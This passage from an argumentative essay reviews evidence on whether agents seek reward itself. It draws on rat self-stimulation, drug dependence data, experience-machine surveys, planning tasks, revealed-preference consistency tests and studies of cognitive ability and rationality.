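Some of the most dramatic evidence for reward-seeking comes from experiments on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) found that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed later experiments in which a rat could step on a pedal to send a half-second current into its own brain. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it was under the only window, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current on, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times when the electrode was in the most effective place. One rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

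To test whether this was just a compulsive movement that a small box encourages, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day, took more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They were evidently learning the way to something they expected to find. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet if they wanted more stimulation. They endured far more painful shocks for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

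According to Schultz and colleagues, rats often choose such stimulation over food and sex as well. This is the closest thing to wireheading in the animal literature, though it falls slightly short of Turner's test, which requires the food to come with no reward. A meal is itself rewarding, so a rat that ignores food for the pedal may be choosing the larger of two rewards. The effect also depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes near the front of the brain, in the septal area, seemed to get enough stimulation. One rat pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

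A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage from the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, tampered with the device to make it stronger, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

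She gave up things she valued for the stimulation, but she also begged for limits on her access to the device, each time demanding it back soon afterwards. Someone who valued the sensation above everything else would have had no reason to ask for limits. The stimulation also weakened her left side and impaired her verbal abilities, so her choices under its influence are a poor guide to what she would have chosen with a clear head.

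The psychiatrist Robert Heath had reported on two other patients in *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963). He concluded that patients will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. So we can't infer from a high rate of pressing that a person or a rat is enjoying it. We also can't estimate how many people would behave like the woman with the dial, because only a handful of cases have been published and there is no count of the patients who had similar electrodes and lost interest.

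### Drugs and the people who stop

The data on drug use cover many more people. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) used a national survey of Americans to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent. The ten-year figures below come from a passage of the paper that Drug Policy Facts quotes.

| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
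|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Cocaine prolongs the effect of dopamine in the brain, yet almost four in five users never become dependent on it. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become dependent, and add that many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. If people generally gave up everything else once they found a more direct route to reward, dependence should be far more common.

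The rates of dependence are still high enough to matter, and the claim that most users avoid dependence doesn't hold for nicotine. Nicotine has the highest rate, even though Robinson and Berridge note that it isn't strongly pleasurable. The rates aren't a reliable ranking of how much reward each drug delivers, since price, law and how often people have the chance to use a drug probably affect them too.

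People who stop may also be pursuing reward in another form. The survey doesn't show whether a man who gives up cocaine to keep his job and his marriage does so because he cares about them or because he thinks they will make him happier than cocaine.

Experiments on rats have the same difficulty, although they offer a much clearer choice. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats press one lever for a drug or a second lever to open a door to a companion. According to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the rats chose the companion more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine and showing signs of addiction. The preference held for both sexes and across different drugs and doses. It weakened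 when the researchers delayed the companion's arrival or punished the rat for choosing company.

The choice also affected later craving. Female rats that the researchers had deprived of methamphetamine pressed the drug lever about 25 times in a half-hour test on the first day and 38 times on the 45th. Females that had given up the drug for company went from about 19 presses to 27, but the rise across that group was too small to count as growing craving.

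*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues in which 94 per cent of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin, a sugar-free sweetener, to intravenous cocaine.

These results are evidence against the idea that a drug always wins because it reaches the reward system more directly. Olds's rats had little in the box besides a pedal, and animals with a better alternative behave differently. But company is rewarding too. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified the neurons that were active while rats socialised with young companions, then let the rats switch those neurons on themselves, which they did repeatedly. A rat that chose company over a drug in Venniro's experiment may therefore have been choosing the larger reward. To find out whether it wanted the companion or the feeling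 of company, we would need to offer it the feeling without the companion.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, would say that people make all their choices for reward. He argues that natural selection is too slow to set an individual's goals, so reward has to shape them, and that addictions earn reward in the same way as sensible habits. Addictions differ in that the preference for them is temporary. A drinker wants a third whisky at eleven at night and wishes at nine the next morning that he hadn't had it, whereas a gardener likes the idea of gardening at both times.

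This explains why the woman begged for limits on her stimulator and then wanted it back, but it doesn't establish that people aim at reward. Turner agrees that reward shapes goals, and Ainslie himself says that a stand-in for a goal can become a goal in its own right if it makes a good enough story. His example is a buyer's belief that Matisse painted her picture. If she would be upset to learn that it was a forgery, she cares who painted it, regardless of how she came to care.

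### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing it was all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to use it, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

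Refusing the machine, like refusing the fitness pill, is evidence that a person wants things besides pleasure. We learn less from it about the learning signal, which isn't part of the story.

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put it to students, 84 per cent turned it down. But they may have had reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Someone might worry that the machine would break, or about the children she would leave behind, even if the story tells her not to. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to a dislike of risk and to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has.

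De Brigard had earlier tested this by reversing the scenario. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, and to choose between staying in it and returning to their real lives. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, another third that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

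Only 13 per cent of those with a prison cell waiting for them wanted to leave, compared with about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives and about half of those who would be rich in Monaco. If most people cared about contact with reality above all, far more should have wanted to leave. Each group had only about 24 people, so a figure of 50 per cent could easily be off by 20 points, but even 70 per cent would be well below what Nozick's explanation suggests.

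The result doesn't favour reward-seeking either, since about half of the students turned down a millionaire's life by the sea to keep the life they had. Basil Smith suggested a reason that has little to do with bias: leaving the machine means losing everyone one knows. A woman who learns that her husband is a simulation may still not want to leave him. In *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey, Weijers set out to test how much relationships matter to these choices. If Smith is right, people hold on to the particular things they have become attached to, which is close to what Turner would predict.

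Weijers also tried to remove the status quo from the story altogether. He described a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and who had enjoyed his time in the machine more. Participants had to say which life would be better for the stranger from then on, ignoring the effects on other people. Fifty-five per cent chose the machine.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, kept the offer personal but made it less strange. In their study, 29 per cent of people would plug into the machine, while 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. Someone who takes the pill doesn't have to lie in a tank and can presumably carry on with ordinary life, so some of the people who refused the machine were objecting to the tank.

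Across these studies, the share of participants who chose the machine or the pill over reality ranged from about one in six, for Nozick's original offer, to nearly nine in ten, when the alternative was a prison cell. A strict reward optimiser wouldn't care whether the pleasure came from a tank or a pill, or whether they were already in the machine, and neither would someone who cared only about reality. Most participants seem to want both pleasure and reality, along with their friends and an undisturbed life.

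### Choosing to be less happy

Herd could still blame bad forecasting, since he thinks people refuse the machine because they picture a crying child and forget that they won't see her cry. Researchers can address this by asking each person which option they expect to make them happier and which they would choose. If someone chooses the option they expect to make them less happy, a mistaken forecast of their own happiness can't explain the choice.

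In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) surveyed 2,699 people, drawn from patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell University students and a national sample reached by telephone. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and time for six hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they thought would make them happier or more satisfied, and which they would choose.

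The two rankings agreed 83 per cent of the time, which supports the view that people mostly pursue their own wellbeing. But the disagreements followed a pattern. In the job scenario, people were more likely to choose the higher salary than to predict that it would make them happier, whereas careless answers should have produced about as many errors in each direction. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and family happiness all helped to explain people's choices after the researchers had accounted for predicted happiness.

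The jobs were imaginary, and some respondents may have said they would choose the money because it sounded responsible. Others may have taken "happier" to mean their mood over the next few weeks. The researchers asked about wellbeing in several ways, including life satisfaction, and the size of the gap varied with the question. So the study doesn't rule out that people maximise some broader kind of satisfaction that no survey question captures. But a theorist who claims this has to define that satisfaction separately from what people choose, or the claim will be true whatever they choose.

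### Whether more sophisticated people choose differently

Herd expects more rational and capable people to pursue reward more strictly. Professional philosophers are a convenient group to check, since they have usually thought about the experience machine for longer than a survey allows. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 13 per cent said they would enter the machine and 77 per cent said they would not. The philosophers were no more willing to enter than Weijers's students and less willing than Hindriks and Douven's participants.

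This counts only a little against Herd, because philosophers are an unusual group and many of them learned the story as a refutation of hedonism. A lecturer who presents the machine every year as something that sensible people refuse will probably refuse it in a survey.

Philosophers' training may not protect them from the biases that affect everyone else. Ordinary people's answers change with details that shouldn't matter. For example, some who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Defenders of Nozick replied that experts would be more careful, but when the philosopher Guido Löhr tested this by giving philosophers several versions of the story, he reported evidence against it. So better reasoning doesn't fully explain why philosophers refuse the machine, though inconsistent answers don't show that they secretly seek reward.

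Psychologists' most widely used measure of planning is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. The task distinguishes model-free learning, in which people repeat what worked, from model-based learning, in which they predict where their actions lead.

In a simple two-stage game, the left button leads to a blue room 70 per cent of the time and a red room 30 per cent of the time, and the right button does the reverse. In each room, the player makes a second choice that may win a coin, and the chances of winning drift slowly. Sometimes a player presses left, lands in the red room by luck and wins. A model-free learner would then press left again because left was followed by a coin, whereas a model-based learner would press right because the coin was in the red room and right usually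 leads there. Over a couple of hundred turns, the pattern of repeats and switches shows how far someone relies on each method, and Daw and colleagues found that people use a mixture.

Planning in this task takes mental effort. In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues had people do it while keeping track of a second task, and their choices became more model-free on the turns when they were busy. In *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress* (2013), Otto, Raio and colleagues found that the stress of holding an arm in ice water reduced planning, mainly in people with less working memory. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (2016), Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues tested 1,413 people online in their larger experiment and found that those who scored higher on a reasoning test planned more.

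In the original task, this gives a supporter of Herd little evidence that clever people pursue reward more effectively, because pressing the better button helps only a little. Say the best choice in the red room wins 70 per cent of the time and the best in the blue room 40 per cent. Pressing right then wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 of the time, and pressing left wins 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. Even a player who knows all the odds gains only 12 percentage points over pressing the wrong button, and real players have to guess the odds as they drift. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed that planners in the standard version earn no more than people who repeat what worked. They designed another version in which planners do earn more.

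Planning better to win a payoff set by an experimenter is not the same as valuing reward itself, even in a version of the two-step task where better planning wins more coins. Everyone who agrees to play tries to win coins. One player may want the money to buy her mother a present, another may want to beat her brother's score, and a third may simply be doing as he was asked. All three could plan equally well and make the same choices. The task doesn't test whether they would choose reward over the things they value, because they never have to give up something they care about to get a coin, and they are never offered the feeling of having won without winning.

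To test Herd's prediction, researchers would have to measure people's planning with the version of the task where planning earns more reward, then offer the same people a pleasant pill that would make them lose something they value. If the best planners accepted more often, that would be the trend Herd expects. Existing planning studies show that able people are better at getting what they want in some settings, but the woman who refused the fitness pill could still score very well on all of them.

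## How consistent people's choices are, and whether ability improves them

In the planning studies, an experimenter decided what counted as winning. Economists can test whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what that person wants. They look for sets of choices that no single ranking of the options could have produced.

### A contradiction in two shopping trips

Suppose a man buys only apples and bread rolls. On Monday an apple costs £2 and a roll £1, and he buys four apples and two rolls. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and he buys two apples and four rolls.

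| Day | Cost of 4 apples and 2 rolls | Cost of 2 apples and 4 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (apple £2, roll £1) | £10, bought | £8 |
| Tuesday (apple £1, roll £2) | £8 | £10, bought |

On Monday he could have had Tuesday's basket and kept £2, so he apparently liked Monday's basket better. On Tuesday he could have had Monday's basket and kept £2, so he apparently liked Tuesday's better. These can't both be true if he prefers more food to less and his tastes stayed the same overnight. (Perhaps he had guests on Tuesday who love rolls. Experimenters try to avoid this problem by collecting all the choices in one sitting.)

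Economists call the general version of this test the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals that the buyer prefers the chosen basket to every other basket she could have afforded. These preferences can form a chain, such as when she picks A over B one day and B over C the next. Her choices break GARP if a chain leads from A to C and she also bought C on a day when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, on which more is better, fits all of them. The test measures preference consistency rather than coherence in the wider sense, and Choi, Kariv and colleagues point out in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013) that it makes no assumptions about what it is reasonable to want.

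A pass-or-fail test is too crude for most purposes, because someone whose choices are inconsistent by a penny fails along with someone who chooses at random. Afriat therefore devised an efficiency index between 0 and 1. To calculate it, we multiply what the person spent each time by a number e, and count the chosen basket as preferred only if the rejected one would have cost no more than this reduced sum. The man with the rolls spent £10 each day and rejected a basket that would have cost £8. At e = 0.9 the reduced sum is £9, which is still more than £8, so his choices still contradict each other. At e = 0.8 the reduced sum is exactly £8, and his choices imply only that he likes each basket at least as much as the other, which is consistent with being indifferent between them. His index is 0.8 because any higher value of e would make his choices contradictory again.

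An index of 0.8 means his choices are consistent if we ignore differences of up to 20 per cent of his spending. Economists often call that 20 per cent waste, which is only roughly accurate. The index depends on the worst contradiction in the list, so 23 sensible purchases and one bad pair can produce the same 0.8 as a list full of bad pairs. Within that contradiction, it depends on the comparison that the smallest budget cut would remove. If Monday's basket had cost £9.50 on Tuesday instead of £8, cutting the budgets by just over 5 per cent would have removed the contradiction, and the index would have been 0.95.

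Choi and colleagues used this index in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each round. Each account had an equal chance of being the only one paid out. Participants received the money from one randomly chosen round, at 25 euro cents a point. The average index was 0.881, so a participant's budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions in their choices.

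Somebody can choose badly and still get a perfect score. Putting every point into the same account is consistent with wanting only that account to pay, but it wastes money whenever the other account is cheaper. Twenty-nine participants did this almost every time. To catch such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice to the data. If both accounts have the same chance of paying, someone who likes 60 points in one and 20 in the other should like the reverse equally well. The average score then fell to 0.733. Somebody who always splits the points equally scores 1 even on the mirrored data, though this takes hardly any thought.

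### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The most famous contradictions in human choice involve gambles. Consider two bets that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used. The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

- safe bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) ÷ 36 = $3.86
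- long shot: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) ÷ 36 = $3.85

Many people who would rather play a safe bet than a long shot put a higher price on the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this preference reversal in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, while 144 never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher.

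If a woman's prices are what the bets are worth to her, a reversal exposes her to a money pump. Suppose she owns the long shot, which she prices at $6, and she prices the safe bet at $3.50. She swaps the long shot for the safe bet, which she prefers, and sells that for $3.50. Then she pays $6 to get the long shot back, so she ends up with the bet she started with and $2.50 less.

In 1979, Grether and Plott set out to show that preference reversal didn't matter to economics. One of their suspicions was that participants had no reason to think hard about imaginary bets, so they paid some of them according to their answers. When no money was at stake, participants who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 56 per cent of the time. With real money, the figure was about 70 per cent. The payments were small, but the result doesn't support the idea that people reverse their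 preferences because they don't care.

Slips of attention should produce reversals in both directions, so the lopsided pattern suggests a steady bias. People may start from the size of the prize when they price a bet, and pay more attention to the odds when they choose between bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, compared both bets with fixed sums of money and attributed only about a tenth of reversals to cyclic preferences. Most came from people overpricing the long shot. A person can therefore have one consistent ranking when she chooses and another when she sets prices, and lose money because the two differ.

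### Cycles and changes of mind

Amos Tversky looked for cycles directly in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, starting with a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble had a 1 in 24 higher chance of winning than the one before and a prize 25 cents smaller, so the last was an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He drew the chances as shaded slices of a disc so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone might then compare neighbours by their prizes, but the first and last gambles by their odds. That person would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the fifth to the first.

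Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. They made each comparison 20 times, and most of them showed the cycle in their majority choices. Even if this result is sound, it is weak evidence of how common cycles are, because he picked both the gambles and the students to produce them.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclic preferences. Suppose the holidaymaker from earlier has three moods, each equally common:

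| Mood | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Seaside | Mountains | City |
| Energetic | Mountains | City | Seaside |
| Sociable | City | Seaside | Mountains |

In any one mood, he ranks the three destinations consistently. But over many days he picks the seaside over the mountains two times in three, the mountains over the city two times in three, and the city over the seaside two times in three. An observer who looks only at which option he picks more often in each pair sees a cycle.

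Changing moods can't explain every pattern of choices. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "seaside over mountains", "mountains over city" and "city over seaside". So however often the holidaymaker's mood changes, the proportions of the time he makes each of these choices can't add up to more than 2. His add up to exactly 2, which is within the limit. If he made each choice 80 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of consistent rankings could account for it.

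Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to a new 18-person version of Tversky's experiment and to data from earlier studies. Allowing for chance, nearly all the choices stayed within the limits. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that much apparent intransitivity is random variation between consistent rankings.

I find this convincing as a criticism of the older evidence, but staying within the limits doesn't prove that a person never cycles. Suppose a man has the full cycle on one day in three, which scores 3, and on the other two days has a ranking that agrees with only one of the statements, which scores 1. His average is about 1.67, well within the limits.

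Changeable rankings can cost a person as much money as cyclic ones. A travel agent who waited until the holidaymaker was in the right mood for each swap could sell him the three £1 swaps from the original money pump, leaving him £3 poorer.

### Errors that look like tastes

To separate a steady bias from noise, researchers have to repeat a choice or vary how they ask for it. If the contradictions keep going in the same direction, as preference reversals do, they probably reflect a bias. The efficiency index can't show whether the man with the rolls prefers whatever is expensive or just made a mistake on Tuesday. Choi and colleagues list slips, oversimplified rules and tastes that shift during the experiment among the possible reasons for failing GARP.

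Noise can also look like a difference in what people want when researchers compare people of different cognitive ability, as Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. Earlier experiments had found that people who score lower on tests of ability are more averse to risk. For example, Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2013) found in *Who Is ‘Behavioral’?* that Chilean high-school students with higher test scores were less likely to avoid small gambles or to be impatient over short delays.

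Andersson and colleagues gave people a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with a coin toss deciding which of two prizes a lottery paid. The safer lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns in every row. The riskier one paid either 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the top row to 220 in the bottom row. Someone who cares only about average winnings should take the safer lottery in the top two rows and the riskier one in the other eight.

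Now suppose Ann and Beth both care only about average winnings, but in each row there is a probability e that Beth loses concentration and picks at random. She takes the safer lottery with probability 1 − e/2 in the top two rows and e/2 in the other eight. Her expected number of safe choices is

2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e.

If e is 0.4, Beth makes 3.2 safe choices on average and Ann makes 2. A researcher who counts safe choices will conclude that Beth is more cautious, when she is only more careless. If careless people also tend to score lower on ability tests, the researcher will mistakenly infer that less able people dislike risk more.

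With a different list of lotteries, carelessness can look like boldness instead of caution. Suppose two moderately cautious people would each take the safer lottery in seven rows out of ten if they made no mistakes, but one is careless and picks the wrong lottery in each row with probability e/2. That person will take the safer lottery 7(1 − e/2) + 3(e/2) = 7 − 2e times on average, or 6.2 times if e is 0.4.

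Andersson and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They recruited participants from a random sample of the Danish population and measured their ability with 20 visual puzzles. On the first list of choices, which left more room for errors towards safety, ability correlated at −0.073 with the number of safe choices among 1,756 people. On the second, which left more room for errors towards risk, the correlation was +0.114 among 1,142 people. The signs were still opposite among the 905 people who completed both lists. When the researchers estimated caution and noise together, ability was related to noise but not significantly to caution.

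The correlations are small, accounting for about 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of the variation in safe choices. Only about one in nine of the people invited took part in the first experiment, so the most careless Danes may be missing from the sample. But it would be very odd if the same people's taste for risk rose with ability on one list and fell with ability on another. More likely, the abler participants had much the same taste for risk as the others and acted on it more reliably.

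### Ability helps people who can see the conflict

The Dutch experiment also found a modest advantage for the groups that people might expect to have one. After allowing for other characteristics, participants with little education scored 2.6 percentage points lower on the efficiency index than those with a lot, and low earners scored 3.3 points lower than high earners. Older people scored 5.1 points lower than the young.

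A subsample of 467 participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between scores on this test and the efficiency index was 0.193. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the people in the top half for reflection would also be in the top half for consistency, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

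Consistency was more strongly related to wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even compared with people of similar income and education. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that people also use elsewhere. They may be right, and the relation barely changed when they controlled for attitudes to risk or for conscientiousness. But consistency was not randomly assigned, so something unmeasured, such as poor health, could reduce both savings and concentration.

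Consistency also may not be a single trait. Of the Dutch participants, 624 had taken part in another experiment, in which researchers estimated how often each person chose at random between lotteries. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.178. How consistently people divided points between accounts was therefore a poor predictor of how consistently they chose from a list of lotteries, although both tasks involve money and risk.

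The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have spent decades testing whether intelligence protects people from biases. In seven experiments reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts in different words, the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, and certainty effects. In a certainty effect, someone may prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

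This counts against the idea that intelligence removes contradictions in general. In a further experiment, however, Stanovich and West found that more able people did avoid some errors. For example, they were less likely to judge an argument by whether they believed its conclusion.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a much stronger connection. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta and Georgia Tech ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. The rationality tests were difficult. On ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule, the average participant got fewer than one right. Short tests like these are unreliable, so the researchers compared estimates of what several tests had in common instead of raw scores. The correlation between intelligence and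 rationality was 0.54. If both again follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of the people in the top half for intelligence would be in the top half for rationality.

The factor leaves out one test because participants who did better on everything else tended to be *further* from its correct answers. Its questions included how likely a patient is to have skin cancer after a positive result, if 1 per cent of people have the disease and the diagnostic test is right 99.5 per cent of the time. The correct answer is 67 per cent. The pattern may be because a bright person who overlooks how rare the disease is says 99.5, about 32 points too high, while someone who has no idea says 50, only 17 points too low. The correlation of 0.54 therefore describes only the three tests that fitted together, which mostly involve probability.

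Researchers disagree about whether rationality is a separate ability. Burgoyne and colleagues think it is, because a correlation of 0.54 is well short of 1. Timothy Bates compared twins and concluded that rationality tests are just another good measure of general ability, according to *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a summary on a forum about intelligence testing. Both studies concern reasoning tests, and neither shows how often a person's preferences form cycles.

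The two sets of results may differ because of how researchers ask the questions. A well-known problem describes Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Burgoyne and colleagues showed participants both statements together, and success on such problems correlated at 0.39 with one of the reasoning tests. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich explains that this and several other biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the question. One group then rates the chance that Linda is a bank teller and another rates the chance that she is a feminist bank teller, so no individual can notice the contradiction between the two ratings.

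Ability seems to help people mostly when the conflicting options are in front of them, and outside the laboratory people seldom see such options together. A man might drive across town to save £10 on a £30 kettle in March, but not to save £10 on a £900 sofa in October. He may be clever enough to spot the conflict but never have a reason to look for it. This fits the earlier argument that agents remove the inconsistencies that they meet often and that leave them worse off. But the samples were mostly students, who differ less in ability than the public does, and this narrow range makes any correlation look weaker than it would be in the public.

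### An extra year of school

Educated people might choose more consistently because they learned to at school, or because consistent people stay at school longer. Two studies come close to separating these explanations by comparing people whose schooling differed for reasons outside their control, but their results differ.

In Malawi, researchers offered a year's tuition and a monthly cash stipend to randomly chosen girls in secondary school. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, the sample was 2,812 girls in grades 9 and 10, from 83 classrooms in 33 public schools. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for such trials, the researchers said they intended to measure rationality with the methods of the Dutch study. Four years after the programme, the choices of girls who had received the offer fitted a utility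 function better than those of the other girls. The gain remained after the researchers allowed for changes in cognitive and other skills, so it doesn't seem to have come simply from higher scores on ability tests.

England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. Someone born in late August could therefore leave a year earlier than someone born a few days later, though the two were otherwise alike. In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of that date and gave them 25 risky choices with real money at stake. The reform had raised the education, qualifications and income of those it affected, but the researchers found no effect on the quality of their decisions.

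Both results can be right. The Malawian girls were only a few years past the programme, while the English participants had left school decades earlier and had much more practice with money. The girls had also received cash, which may have affected them in other ways. The English reform did not affect pupils who would have stayed in school anyway. If a quarter of pupils stayed only because of the law, and the extra year raised their efficiency index by 4 percentage points, the average for the whole age group would rise by 1 point, which is easy to miss.

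The two studies suggest that schooling can make people more consistent but doesn't do so reliably. They don't show whether intelligence itself has an effect. Researchers can't randomly assign intelligence, and the Malawian result suggests that education may improve choices in some way that ability tests don't measure.

### Shortcuts worth taking

So far I have treated inconsistency as a fault. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, propose judging a way of thinking by its results minus its costs. A person has limited time, memory and attention, and the best method for her is the one with the highest value of

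expected benefit of the decision − cost of the thinking it requires.

Suppose a shopper can compare two jars of coffee in two ways. A quick glance at the labels finds the better buy 80 per cent of the time. Working out the price per gram finds it 95 per cent of the time but takes a minute, which she values at 30p. If the better buy saves her £1, the glance is worth 80p on average and the calculation is worth 65p (95p − 30p), so she should glance and accept that she will sometimes contradict herself. If she is choosing a boiler and the better buy saves £100, the glance is worth £80 and the calculation £94.70. The calculation becomes worthwhile once the saving exceeds £2, because the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy are then worth more than 30p.

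The same reasoning makes the Dutch participants look less foolish. Someone who gave up 12 per cent of a €10 payout would lose €1.20 if that round were paid, but the chance of that was only 1 in 25, so her expected loss was about 5 cents. Few people would concentrate for an extra minute to earn 5 cents, and more than a hundred of the participants might reasonably have decided to finish quickly instead.

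Unlike ordinary talk of human irrationality, this theory predicts that people will contradict themselves less when mistakes matter more and when they have more time. Lieder and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, which studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. As the theory predicts, people stayed closer to the starting number when taking time was penalised more heavily, and moved further from it when errors were.

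Other results fit the theory less well. Real money didn't reduce the reversals in Grether and Plott's experiment. Enke and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, offered some of 1,236 students in Nairobi very large payments for correct answers to four kinds of problem that usually produce biases. Those offered them took 40 per cent longer, evidently because they thought the problems deserved more effort, as the theory predicts, but they did only slightly better or no better. Perhaps they didn't know a better method, in which case their errors came from a lack of knowledge and it is misleading to call them a sensible way to save effort.

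If people contradict themselves only to save effort, they should change their answers once someone else has done the thinking. Stanovich and West (1999) tested this in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* by giving participants arguments for and against the textbook answer and then repeating the problems. On several problems, answers moved towards the textbook one, but some mistakes about probability persisted.

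The theory becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders infer how burdensome thinking is from the same choices they want to explain. Suppose the shopper still only glances at the labels when £50 depends on it. Doing the calculation would gain her £7.50 on average, so she has apparently made a mistake. A defender can answer that avoiding a minute of arithmetic must be worth more than £7.50 to her, or that she can't use the careful method. With enough freedom to adjust the burden of thinking and the list of available methods, he could explain any behaviour, just as an outsider can invent a utility function for a robot that twitches.

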